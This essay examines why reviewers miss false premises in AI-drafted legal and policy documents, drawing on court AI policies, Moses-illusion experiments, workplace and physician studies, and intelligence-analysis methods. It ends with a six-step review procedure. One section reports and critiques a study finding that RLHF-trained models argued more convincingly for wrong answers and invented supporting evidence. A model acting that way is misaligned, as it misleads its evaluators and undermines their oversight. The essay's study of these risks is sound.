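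Something similar can happen with statutes, and the end of Chevron deference changes what happens when they are unclear. If a federal grant law left "State" undefined, an agency might once have adopted a reasonable reading that included Washington DC, and a court might have deferred to it. Judges now decide the meaning themselves, so the agency can be less sure that its reading will survive. If the law expressly lists only the 50 states, deference would never have helped, and people in DC would miss out on the grant's benefits until Congress amended the law.

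Fewer people usually review a contract. Suppose a company asks a model for an employment contract for a designer in California, and the model includes a clause that bars her from working for a competitor for a year after she leaves. The clause works only if the law enforces such bans, but California law makes them void in nearly all employment contracts. The company may discover this only when the designer leaves and it tries to stop her. Or she may believe the clause and turn down a better job. In that case the false premise harms only her and there is no lawsuit, which is one reason counting court cases would understate the harm.

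Some institutions have issued general warnings against this use of AI. The New York court system, in an interim AI policy that binds its judges and staff, considers general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal writing and research because they may produce incorrect or fabricated citations and analysis. The warning about analysis matters here because the designer's contract would probably contain no citations, and a draft without citations can still get the law wrong.

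People with little money or legal help are likely to suffer more than their share of these harms. *From Process to Evidence* reports that Dahl and colleagues found the risks of legal AI fall most heavily on litigants in lower courts or less prominent jurisdictions and on those least able to judge how far to trust the output. It also reports that low-income Americans receive insufficient help with 92% of their civil legal problems. For many of them, a chatbot may be the only help available. This is a reason to make such tools safer, but it doesn't follow that the tenant in Rochester would be better off with no help at all.

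### Frequency, severity and the chance of being caught

Risk analysis splits a failure into how often it occurs, how severe it is and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. *From Process to Evidence* applies this to legal AI. The House case suggests one addition, which is that an error costs something even when a reviewer catches it. A simple version of the calculation is

expected cost per draft = f × [(1 − c) × s + c × r],

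where f is the share of drafts with the error, c is the chance that someone catches it in time, s is the cost if nobody does, and r is the cost of repair if somebody does. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

| | Invented citation | False premise about legal powers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts (f) | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of being caught (c) | 95% | 40% |
| Cost if missed (s) | $5,000 | $50,000 |
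| Cost of repair (r) | $50 | $1,000 |
| Expected cost per draft | $59.50 | $1,520 |

In this example, the false premise is a quarter as common but about 25 times as costly. Catching every invented citation would save less than $50 per draft. Raising the chance of catching the false premise from 40% to 80% would save $980. Different numbers would give a different answer, but the example shows why a team that worries only about the most frequent error can spend its time on the wrong one.

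Most of the values in this table haven't been measured. *From Process to Evidence* finds that studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail at one point in time, using methods too different to compare. They don't grade how severe the failures are or measure how likely a reviewer is to notice them. The error rates given earlier for specialised research tools, 17% to 33%, therefore estimate f for one set of questions, and a reviewer still has no measured value for c or s.

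An average also doesn't show who pays. A £500 fine may matter more to a woman who rents out a spare room every August than a lost court case does to the council. If the council counted only its own expenses, it would leave her loss out of the calculation.

### What lawyers have to check

Legal institutions have mostly responded by telling lawyers to review AI output carefully. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, said that lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations", and that the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives her a reasonable basis for relying on the results. She may also draw on the expertise of others.

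New York's court system adopted its own policy, 22 NYCRR Part 161, in March 2026, effective 1 June. It permits the use of AI and includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Where a judge adopts the rule, anyone who files a document written with AI must understand the tool's capabilities and limitations, "carefully review" the document and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Signing the document certifies that this review took place, and the court may impose sanctions if it didn't. These duties also apply to people without a lawyer.

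The tenant's brief in Rochester would pass the most concrete part of this rule, the part about fabricated cases, because the Manhattan case is real. Whether he reviewed the brief "carefully" depends on whether a careful person in his position would have checked for a Fourth Department decision, and nothing in the passages quoted here covers that. The rule is therefore clearest about fabricated cases, which are the easiest error to look up. A judge could still treat a missed controlling decision as a failure of careful review, but the tenant would have had little warning of what to look for.

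Neither document governs how congressional staff write bills, and the rules there are less clear to the staff who must follow them. One aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he wasn't sure exactly what congressional rules permit, although his office already uses Claude to run its communications budget. Representative Norma Torres said responsibility for legislation rests with members and their staff and "cannot be outsourced to a chatbot". But voters can hold a member responsible for a definition only if they know about it. In Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, the lawyer Kay Firth-Butterfield says the public cannot question how and why lawmakers used these tools.

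### Process in place of evidence

James Bryan Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, argues in *From Process to Evidence* that too little is currently known for lawyers to carry out duties like these properly. To check a tool's work in proportion to the risk, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails at a given task and how easily she would notice. Lawyers have no shared body of evidence on either point. Instead, Williams argues, institutions prescribe process: written policies, training, pilot projects and human review.

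His examples from New York are fairly persuasive. The state bar's AI committee acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks weren't available and questioned whether people can supervise a tool they don't understand, but it still told lawyers to vet tools for reliability and accuracy. Guidance for legal aid organisations tells them to define their own success metrics, including error rates, although they have few resources for such work. The court system's approval of a tool for its staff covers whether the tool is technologically safe to use, but not whether it suits a particular task.

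Local tests don't solve the problem either. A law firm might try a tool on a dozen short contracts, find the results acceptable and then use it on a 200-page lease. The firm learns little from its test about how the tool will handle the lease, and other firms never see the results. The developer may also change the model without changing its name, so even a good test can go out of date.

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed documents containing AI hallucinations despite the law firm's written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently. The court's response included ordering the lawyer to attend training courses on AI tools. Williams attributes the failure to the policy, which required verification but did not specify how much was needed for this tool and this task.

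That diagnosis may blame the missing error rates too much. Anyone who files a citation should check that the case exists, whether the tool invents one case in ten or one in a thousand. A lawyer who ignored a simple instruction to verify might have ignored a more precise one too. But if a written policy can't prevent errors that a database search would expose, it is even less likely to keep a reader from overlooking a premise the draft never states.

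There is also some tension in Williams's argument. He says that a generated document is a single piece of writing, so a judgment about one output doesn't generalise to others. But a lawyer also can't tell from a tool's average error rate whether the brief on her desk is wrong. Williams is right to ask for better evidence, which would help her decide which tools to use and where to spend her time. But she can check whether the Fourth Department has ruled on a point without knowing how often the tool gets this wrong, if she thinks to check. A firm could prompt her by replacing "verify the output" in its policy with "confirm that each case binds the court where you are filing".

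## Why careful readers miss them

An instruction such as "confirm that each case binds the court where you are filing" helps with a premise that somebody has already thought of. The firm depends on readers to notice the rest, and they often don't, even when they know the relevant facts and have good reason to look. Experiments point to several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

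None of the experiments described here used a bill, a contract or a legal memo. Participants answered trivia questions, reviewed an office proposal, edited replies to patients, or judged a model's computer programs and its answers about long texts. The office proposal comes closest to policy work. Applying any of these results to a by-law is an inference, which is safer for some results than for others.

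### The Moses illusion

When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", even though most of them know the ark was Noah's. The question presupposes that Moses took the animals, and people accept this without noticing, an effect called the Moses illusion.

Erickson and Mattson published the first experiments on the Moses illusion in 1981. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) summarise the results in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*. Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer, but people still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if they were sound. In another experiment, participants judged statements true or false, and the wrong name came at the start: "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark." The error rate fell to 26.5%. When Erickson and Mattson tried other names,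 they found that the closer a name was in meaning to Noah, the more people missed the error. The illusion disappeared when the name was Nixon.

A common explanation, partial matching, is that readers compare a sentence with what they remember only until enough of it fits. A biblical figure, an ark and pairs of animals fit well enough. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) also links the error to how closely the two names are related, but proposes that readers have both correct and incorrect intuitions, and that the answer depends on how these interact.

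People seem to miss the mistake, rather than notice it and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. Two psychologists, Reder and Kusbit, told some participants to take the questions literally and others to ignore small inaccuracies, and ignoring the errors was easier. If people were noticing the errors and choosing to overlook them, taking the questions literally should have been easier, because it leaves out the step of overlooking.

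Speckmann and Unkelbach tested the same idea by offering "can't say" as an answer to every question. Their 98 students chose it for 39% of the distorted questions (the hit rate, or share of flawed items that a reader flags) and 11% of the sound ones (the false alarm rate). They gave the Moses-type answer to almost half of the distorted questions. Some of that may have been ignorance, because a separate group of students knew the correct term only about 70% of the time. In later experiments, participants could win or lose money depending on their answers. This weakened the illusion only slightly, so lack of effort can't be the main cause.

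In a policy draft, the equivalent of Moses would be a phrase that is nearly right. Suppose the town has a register of landlords but no licensing scheme. Even if the official maintains the register herself, she could read past "the existing licensing scheme", because the two have so much in common. She would probably notice "the existing parking scheme", as Erickson and Mattson's participants noticed Nixon. A model picks likely continuations, so its false presuppositions will tend to be plausible, which makes them harder for reviewers to notice.

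The true-or-false experiment suggests that stating a premise separately is a partial remedy. "The town has a licensing scheme" is easier to reject on its own than as part of a recommendation about something else. People in the experiment still accepted about a quarter of the false statements. Erickson and Mattson also changed the position of the name and the type of question together, so their result doesn't show which change helped.

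The illusion also explains only part of the problem. It occurs when readers miss a word that conflicts with something they already know. No word in the licensing advice conflicts with the council's lack of power to fine, and the official may never have known the legal position, so paying closer attention to the wording would not help her.

### Expert readers

A council could give the draft to a specialist. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) tested whether people still miss false premises when they read about their own field. Graduate students in biology and history were asked to watch for errors while answering questions from both subjects. One question, "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?", contained an error because the forty-niners were looking for gold.

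Students accepted fewer false presuppositions in their own subject and were less likely to repeat the false details later. But they still missed some, even when Cantor and Marsh bolded and underlined the errors. The students presumably saw the words, so they are unlikely to have missed the errors by skipping over them. Cantor and Marsh conclude that people often judge truth by shortcuts and don't retrieve the relevant fact, even when they know it very well.

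A licensing lawyer should therefore catch more than a general policy officer, but she may still read past a false phrase about licensing. Highlighting the key terms in a draft also seems unlikely to be enough to protect her. Graduate students are not practising lawyers, though, and trivia questions are much shorter than memos. A lawyer with twenty years' experience might do better than these students, but she would have to find an unmarked phrase somewhere in ten pages.

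A reader who misses a false presupposition may also rely on it later. Participants in this kind of experiment sometimes use the false detail to answer other questions. A committee member who reads past "the existing licensing scheme" might mention the scheme in a meeting a month later, and her colleagues would then hear of it from a person rather than an AI draft.

### Polished drafts

Readers also use a document's appearance to judge how much checking it needs. Atlassian, a workplace software company, tested this in an experiment with 903 knowledge workers. Each reviewed a proposal to reduce requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two deliberate flaws. It called for a self-help website but included no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the website rather than by the number of requests.

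Both flaws are easy to restate as hidden premises. The proposal works only if employees find the website without being directed there, and its measure of success works only if more visits mean fewer requests.

Atlassian randomly assigned each reviewer to one of three versions: a rough draft, a version that AI had polished, or the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback. Compared with reviewers of the rough draft, reviewers of the polished one were 22% less likely to flag one of the flaws, 15% less likely to flag the other, and 18% less willing to give feedback. They were also 2.5 times as likely to rate the draft as highly finalised and 1.7 times as likely to agree that its author had put in a lot of effort.

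Reviewers spent 62% more time on the polished version and read it 31% more slowly, so skimming doesn't explain the result. Slow reading might even have helped, since Speckmann and Unkelbach cite research in which text that was harder to process weakened the Moses illusion. A more likely explanation is that the polished version looked finished. When it was labelled an early draft, the share of reviewers who considered it highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%, and reviewers were as willing to criticise it as the rough draft.

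Atlassian ran this study itself, and there are good reasons to be cautious about it. It reports relative changes for the two flaws without the underlying rates. A 22% fall could mean that detection went from 90% to about 70%, or from 10% to about 8%, which would be very different problems. A language model coded the written answers, so the results depend partly on how well it recognised reviewers' descriptions of the flaws. All the reviewers also read about the same proposal, so it is hard to separate the effect of polish in general from the effect of this particular rewrite.

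Atlassian also says that managers and people over 45 were largely immune to the effect, while younger and entry-level staff did much worse with the polished draft. That fits Cantor and Marsh's finding that expertise helps. But "largely immune" only means that polish made little difference to these groups, and they may still have missed both flaws often.

An early-draft label would be easy for a council to add and is worth trying. Atlassian added the label and the request for feedback together, so the council should use both. But a by-law can't still be labelled an early draft when the full council votes on it. If nobody has checked by then whether the council has the power to fine, the councillors will see a finished document with the premise still in it.

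### Relying on a draft that is usually right

People who use AI drafts at work also learn that most of them are acceptable. Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation to study how 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area handled the exceptions. Each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending." The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts.

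Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

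For any one flawed draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the error, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average. Only one physician corrected all four flawed drafts. Between 35% and 45% of participants sent the flawed drafts without editing them.

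In the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. *From Process to Evidence* distinguishes trust, an attitude towards a tool, from reliance, acting on its output. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Trusting the drafts was quite reasonable, since 14 of the 18 had no planted error, but relying on the other four was a mistake.

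Biro and colleagues suggest that this high share of sound drafts may have reduced the physicians' vigilance. The trivia experiments offer some support. In *Memory and the Moses illusion*, Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) varied how often questions contained errors and found that people caught more of them when they were common. If the same applies to legal drafts, a better model could make each remaining error harder to catch. As an invented example, suppose a better model reduces flawed drafts from 20 in 100 to 5, while reviewers go from catching half of them to catching a fifth. The number that gets through still falls, from 10 to 4, but that is a 60% drop, compared with a 75% drop in flawed drafts.

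Medical Economics lists other possible explanations, including fatigue and the tendency to stop considering alternatives once a plausible answer is on the page. The study can't separate them. All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the study also can't show how many would have made the same mistakes without a draft. A physician writing to the child's parents from scratch might also have thought of a stomach virus.

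The sample is small, so if 5 of 20 physicians catch an error, the true rate for similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that professional review reliably catches errors in AI drafts. The physicians were qualified and had the patient's message in front of them, and the draft was only a short reply. A council lawyer reviewing a ten-page by-law has a harder job in some ways, although she may be under less time pressure.

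### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

The causes discussed so far lie mainly with the reader. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether training a model on human judgments (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback) can also make its errors harder to spot. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, the model could learn to produce more of them.

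Wen and colleagues tested small models of the time on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two scoring systems, one based on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies.

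The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong output as correct:

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, scored on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, scored on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. On the reading questions, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence for them, such as economic statistics. Before training, a model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and ran slightly more tests than before, but still made more mistakes.

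Many took this as evidence that ordinary training produces misleading models. A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, ICLR Blogposts) casts serious doubt on that. In the reading task, the training code cut off the passages so early that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The scoring model never received the passage. The model in training therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could learn to sound convincing.

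Chandna, Fluri and Carroll corrected these problems for the version scored on general preferences and switched to a newer model with room for the whole passage. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer became less accurate as its scores rose. They didn't rerun the human evaluation or correct the other two set-ups. They also found cut-off text in the programming task, but would be "somewhat surprised" if it explained most of the effect there.

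*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting off long text is common in training software and that withholding the passage from the scoring model was deliberate. They argue that real supervisors don't have time to check long documents either. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

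The critics make the stronger argument about what standard training does, and the percentages in the table shouldn't be used to predict how today's models behave. But evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, regardless of what went wrong in training. This narrower result shows that text can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, and that readers can be fooled even with the source beside them.

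The disputed set-up may even resemble policy drafting when neither the model nor the person rating its by-law has any facts about the town. Training on such ratings could reward drafts that only sound suitable, but neither group of researchers tested whether it does.

### Whether review can find what is missing

Williams argues in *From Process to Evidence* that because nothing in an output points to what it leaves out, reviewing the output can't satisfy a duty to find omissions "even in principle". Biro's physician study seems to contradict this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Biro's physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors, unlike language models given a similar job.

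The figures for the individual drafts fit that description. Five of the 20 physicians noticed that the reply about the sick child had missed the ketoacidosis. No more than seven caught any one of the other errors, including the misspelled medicine, which was visible on the page. The study shows that some readers find omissions, but with differences of at most two people, it can't show that omissions are as easy to find as other errors.

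However, these physicians also had the patient's message, which described the child's symptoms, and the medical training to know what the symptoms meant. A physician who had seen only the reply about stomach viruses, and knew nothing about the child, would have had no reason to suspect diabetes. Williams is right about a reader in that position. But a professional reviewer is rarely in it, and a duty of careful review presumably requires her to use the file and what she knows.

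Atlassian's reviewers could also use outside knowledge. The proposal gave no sign that an adoption plan was missing, but anyone who has watched colleagues ignore a new internal website could notice the omission.

Williams would probably answer that the physicians who caught the error had redone the work. They did make the diagnosis themselves, but they redid only the part that mattered, which may have taken a few seconds. A lawyer who wonders whether the Fourth Department has ruled on a point can likewise search for a ruling without rewriting the brief.

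Williams's argument is much stronger if the duty is to make sure nothing important is missing. Finding one omission doesn't show that there are no others, so the lawyer would have to research the whole question to rule out any missing authority, which is the work she wanted the tool to do. Elsewhere in the paper, Williams says only that a reviewer "will struggle" to detect an omission. That weaker claim fits the evidence well, since 15 of 20 physicians missed the ketoacidosis.

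Legal omissions also differ in where the missing information is. If the official told the model by email that the town has only a landlord register, a reviewer can compare the email with the draft. If the official left that out, a colleague who works in housing may know it. The Fourth Department's decision may be in neither the file nor the reviewer's memory. A lawyer in Rochester who handles tenancy cases might recall it, but the tenant who wrote his own brief almost certainly won't. The physicians' success with omissions is good evidence for comparing a draft with its source and for choosing reviewers who know the subject, but it offers little evidence about authorities that a reviewer would have to find by research.

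A reviewer should therefore have the original request and the supporting file, and enough time to read them. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators the passage but only three minutes. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

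## Finding the premises in a draft

A reviewer who has the request, the file and enough time can follow a six-step procedure. She notes the setting before she opens the draft, reads the request, compares each conclusion with its reasons, searches for wording that takes something for granted, rereads the draft from the viewpoint of two people it affects, and writes the premise list. The order matters most at the start, because once she has read the draft she can no longer say what she would have expected without it.

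### Where the steps come from

The steps are based on methods for checking intelligence reports, military plans and software specifications. A false premise in any of these documents can go unnoticed until people act on the document.

The Key Assumptions Check comes from intelligence analysis. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) tells analysts to write down their current conclusion, list the stated and unstated premises it needs, ask why each must be true, and keep only those the conclusion depends on. The primer's example is the 2002 hunt for the Washington-area sniper. The search centred on a white man in a white van, but there were two snipers, neither was white, and they drove a blue car.

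*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army's long-range planning. It calls an assumption important if its negation would significantly change an organisation's plans or operations, which is the negation test applied to plans. One Army plan assumed that the Army would fight alongside other countries' forces. This assumption wasn't important in that sense, because the plan would stay the same even if the Army fought some war alone. The plan also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and it would be in serious trouble if they weren't. Dewar's later book of the same title replaced "important" with "load-bearing".

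Perspective-based reading comes from software engineering, where people inspect a specification (the document that describes what a program should do) before anyone writes the program. Each inspector reads it as one of the people who will depend on it, such as the tester or the user. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues also have each reader produce something, such as tests from the tester or a manual from the reader standing in for the user. Someone who has to use the document to finish a task is more likely to notice that something is missing.

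### Step 1: Note the setting before reading the draft

The reviewer starts by writing a line each on the jurisdiction, date, instrument, readers, decision and limits. For the by-law on holiday flats, her notes might look like this:

| Item | Note |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | This town; by-laws made under the licensing act |
| Date | Full council votes on 20 January |
| Instrument | A binding by-law, not guidance |
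| Readers | Hosts, mostly without lawyers; the licensing officer |
| Decision | Whether to make hosts register |
| Limits | One inspector; power to fine unknown |

Suppose the draft contains the sentence "This by-law comes into force on 1 January," and a note gives the date of the council's vote as 20 January. The sentence then depends on the premise that the council can make rules for days that have already passed, which a reader could not find from the sentence alone.

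If she read the draft first, she would probably take her answers from it. Intelligence analysts call this anchoring, the tendency for later judgments to stay close to the first important piece of information. Ehrlich (2026), in *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, describes a related problem among lawyers. Skilled readers automatically supply what they expect a text to contain, so an expert may accept plausible legal language more readily than a beginner. He argues that careful rereading can't solve this and that lawyers have to compare the document with its source. Notes made in advance give the reviewer an outside check on the draft, although they are only as reliable as her own knowledge.

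Notes that agree with the draft on every point, or repeat its phrases, suggest that she looked at the draft before writing them. Guesses are also a bad sign. If she doesn't know whether the council can fine anyone, the right entry is "unknown", and the council's power to fine becomes a candidate for the premise list.

### Step 2: Read the request

The next document to read is the request, still before the draft. Suppose it was:

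> Draft a by-law that makes hosts register, with penalties high enough to deter them from ignoring it.

This leaves open who counts as a host and who collects the penalties. The reviewer lists these gaps and later finds the words in the draft that fill them. If the draft defines a host as "the owner of the property", the model has excluded tenants who sublet, a choice the official may never have considered.

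The request also contains assumptions. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) warns analysts about questions that presuppose their own solution and questions with an assumption built in, such as whether Taiwan's government will collapse "when" China launches rockets into Taiwan. The official's request has both problems, because it assumes that the council can set penalties and that a by-law is the right way to get hosts onto a register. The agency recommends restating the question, broadening and narrowing it, and asking "why?" several times. If asked why she wants heavy penalties, the official might say that she needs a complete register. A free one-page form might get more hosts to register than a fine would. The agency says this process takes 5 to 10 minutes with practice, though beginners tend to think it takes too long.

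Requests can also explain what is missing from legal research. Ehrlich describes lawyers who ask a model for a case that "stands for" a proposition, confirm that the case supports it, and stop. They haven't asked for contrary authority, so a memo based on the answer depends on the premise that none exists. A reviewer who sees only the memo might assume that someone searched for it.

A reviewer can easily list what the request leaves out while accepting everything it includes. If her notes contain no doubts about the request itself, she should read it again. If nobody kept the request, she should ask the person who typed it what it contained. If she can't find out, she can't tell which choices were the official's and which were the model's, and she should record this in the premise list.

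### Step 3: Compare each conclusion with its reasons

The reviewer can now open the draft. For each recommendation, she writes down the conclusion, the stated reasons, and what is missing between them. Take the sentence:

> Noise complaints have doubled since last summer, so the council should cap holiday lets at 200.

The conclusion is that the council should cap holiday lets, and the reason given is that noise complaints have risen. One missing premise is that the council has the power to impose a cap. The negation test shows that the argument also needs a premise linking the noise to holiday lets, because it would fail if all the extra complaints came from two new bars.

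The test shows that there is a gap, but the wording of the premise still matters. Here are three attempts:

| Wording | If it is false | If it is true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the extra complaints are about holiday lets. | The argument fails. | A cap might still achieve almost nothing. | Too weak |
| Holiday lets caused all the extra complaints. | The argument may survive, because "most" could be enough. | The cap has a cause to act on. | Stronger than needed |
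| Holiday lets caused enough of the extra complaints that a cap of 200 would noticeably reduce them. | The argument fails. | The noise is a reason for the cap. | About right |

The weak version would be true even if three people had complained about holiday flats and three hundred about the bars. It passes the negation test but doesn't close the gap in the argument, so the reviewer also has to check whether the conclusion follows when the premise is true. A colleague could refute the strong version with a single complaint about a bar and wrongly conclude that the advice was unsound.

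A recommendation may also have more than one reason. If the draft argues separately that holiday lets push up rents, the cap might still be justified even if they don't cause the noise. The reviewer should test each reason on its own, then ask whether the reasons that hold up would justify the same cap. A cap of 200 might be reasonable for limiting noise but far too high to affect rents.

Operative provisions (the parts of a by-law or contract that create rights and duties) are usually written without reasons. To find the premises of one, the reviewer writes down its intended legal effect and asks what must be true for the provision to have that effect.

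A long draft contains more sentences than anyone will want to test this way. Dewar and colleagues advise starting with statements that reflect a choice. An army that decides to stress offensive operations must believe something about the wars it will fight, but wanting high-quality soldiers doesn't reflect a choice, because every army wants them. In the by-law's covering report, "Inspections will concentrate on the old town" is worth testing before "The scheme will be fair and efficient", because somebody could reasonably have chosen the suburbs instead.

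The most common mistake is to restate the conclusion as a premise. "A cap of 200 is the right policy" passes the negation test, but nobody can check it without redoing the whole argument. If most of a reviewer's premises are like this, she has stopped too early and should ask what would make each one true.

### Step 4: Search for wording that presupposes

A reader can miss a false presupposition that a word search would find. As the experiments on the Moses illusion showed, people read past a phrase that is nearly right, even when they know better. A search for "existing" stops at every occurrence, however plausible the sentence around it. The main terms to look for are:

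| Search for | Write down |
|---|---|
| "existing", "current" | that the thing exists |
| "continue", "remain", "resume" | that it is happening now or happened before |
| "shall", "must" | who has the duty, and that they have the power and staff to carry it out |
| "will" | the prediction, if there is one |
| terms used without a definition | what the term must mean for the provision to work |

The sentence "The Housing Standards Team shall continue to inspect registered flats under the existing code" presupposes that a team of that name exists, that inspections already take place and that there is a code. The duty it gives the team depends on a right to enter people's homes and on staff to do the visits. The term "registered" needs a definition because the town already has a register of landlords, and the term could refer to that register or the new one.

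The advice to search for "will" comes from Lessonist's *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar A Tool for Reducing Avoidable Surprises* (2026), a blog summary of Dewar's book. Planners write sentences like "Technology will reshape the sector", which look like facts but are predictions. Lessonist goes too far in treating every "will" as an assumption the plan depends on, since a plan rarely depends on a sentence like "The committee will meet at seven". The summary also recommends searching for "must", which planners use for actions they consider non-negotiable. In a by-law, "must" usually creates a duty, so the search is useful there for a different reason.

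Each presupposition should go into the notes as a full sentence, such as "The town has a code for inspecting holiday flats," so that a colleague can confirm or deny it.

The search can also leave a reviewer too confident. No search term would have led her to the council's missing power to fine. If everything on her premise list comes from this step, she has only the premises that are easiest to find and has probably missed some that matter more.

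### Step 5: Reread as the people affected

The reviewer now reads the draft as someone bound by it, and then as the official who has to apply it. Each reading should produce something, as in perspective-based reading. As the host, she writes the list of things she would have to do. As the official, she drafts the first letter to a host who hasn't complied. Suppose the text is:

> Hosts must show their registration number in every advertisement within seven days of registering.

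The woman who rents out a spare room every August advertises with a card in a shop window, and she can't tell whether the provision covers it. If the seven days run from the day she sends the form and the council takes three weeks to issue a number, she will break the rule through no fault of her own. The provision therefore depends on the council issuing numbers almost immediately.

The licensing officer faces other problems in writing his letter. He has to identify the host, but a booking website may show only a first name and an approximate location. He also has to state what happens next, but the draft may not include a penalty, deadline or appeal. Basili and colleagues have testers ask whether someone else could interpret the requirement differently, a question that suits the officer well. If he counts shop-window cards and his replacement doesn't, hosts will get different treatment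 under the same rule.

Dewar uses the example of someone planning a romantic dinner to show why it helps to consider the other person's view. The planner may worry about the weather, the traffic and the table on the patio but never ask whether the guest eats seafood, a question the guest would find hard to overlook.

If both readings produce only comments on style, the reviewer is still reading as an editor, often because she imagined "the public" instead of a particular person with a spare room. She should finish the host's list and the officer's letter before deciding that the draft has no hidden premises.

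### Step 6: Write the premise list

The notes from the earlier steps will overlap and contain half-formed questions, so the last step is to turn them into a list that somebody else can use. A good item would be "The licensing act lets the council set penalties by by-law (clause 6 needs this)," because a reader can check whether the claim is true and see which part of the draft would fail if it isn't. "Penalties?" makes no claim, and "The legal position is satisfactory" is too vague to check.

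Dewar's second reason for writing the list down is that other people can add to it. He suggests presenting it with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." A fresh reader can then add an assumption that seems obvious to her but isn't on the list, and he reports that some of the most critical assumptions are found this way. The reader might be the housing colleague who knows that the town has only a register of landlords.

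Dewar and colleagues advise erring on the side of inclusion when listing assumptions. They set no maximum, though they remark that 2,000 is clearly too many. They also want the organisation's leaders involved in any decision to cut important assumptions, because dropping one removes an option that the leaders might have wanted to consider. In a council, for example, a junior officer shouldn't quietly delete "The council will fund a second inspector next year" because the budget is contentious. Someone will still have to check the items and decide which deserve the most attention, but that is easier once they are all written down.

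Nobody can know that a list of premises is complete. Dewar and colleagues accept this and recommend carrying the list over from one planning round to the next, so that it improves with use. The reviewer of the town's next by-law can start from this list. However, people may copy a reused list without thinking, and a list that is still unchanged at the third by-law has probably been copied this way.

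### What trials have found

Nobody has tested these six steps as a single procedure, and the evidence on the methods behind them is uneven. The negation test is sound because of what it means for a conclusion to depend on a premise, but it would take an experiment to show whether people who use it find more hidden premises.

The Key Assumptions Check is one of the structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods that US intelligence agencies have used more widely since their failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that the techniques had received little systematic evaluation. The few relevant studies had mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments with military analysts and made little difference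 in the other. Comparing competing explanations reduced confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) only among people without a professional background in intelligence. Appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view under attack. None of these results is about the Key Assumptions Check itself.

Artner and colleagues also read 29 longer CIA assessments, six of which explicitly used structured techniques. One of the six relied largely on a check of four key assumptions. For each assumption, the analysts weighed the evidence on both sides, considered what would follow if it was wrong, and looked for signs that it was no longer true. Artner and colleagues thought this improved the analysis. The check is a good model for a premise list, but their finding is weak evidence that it works, because they judged quality themselves and the analysts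 who chose the technique may have been unusually careful anyway.

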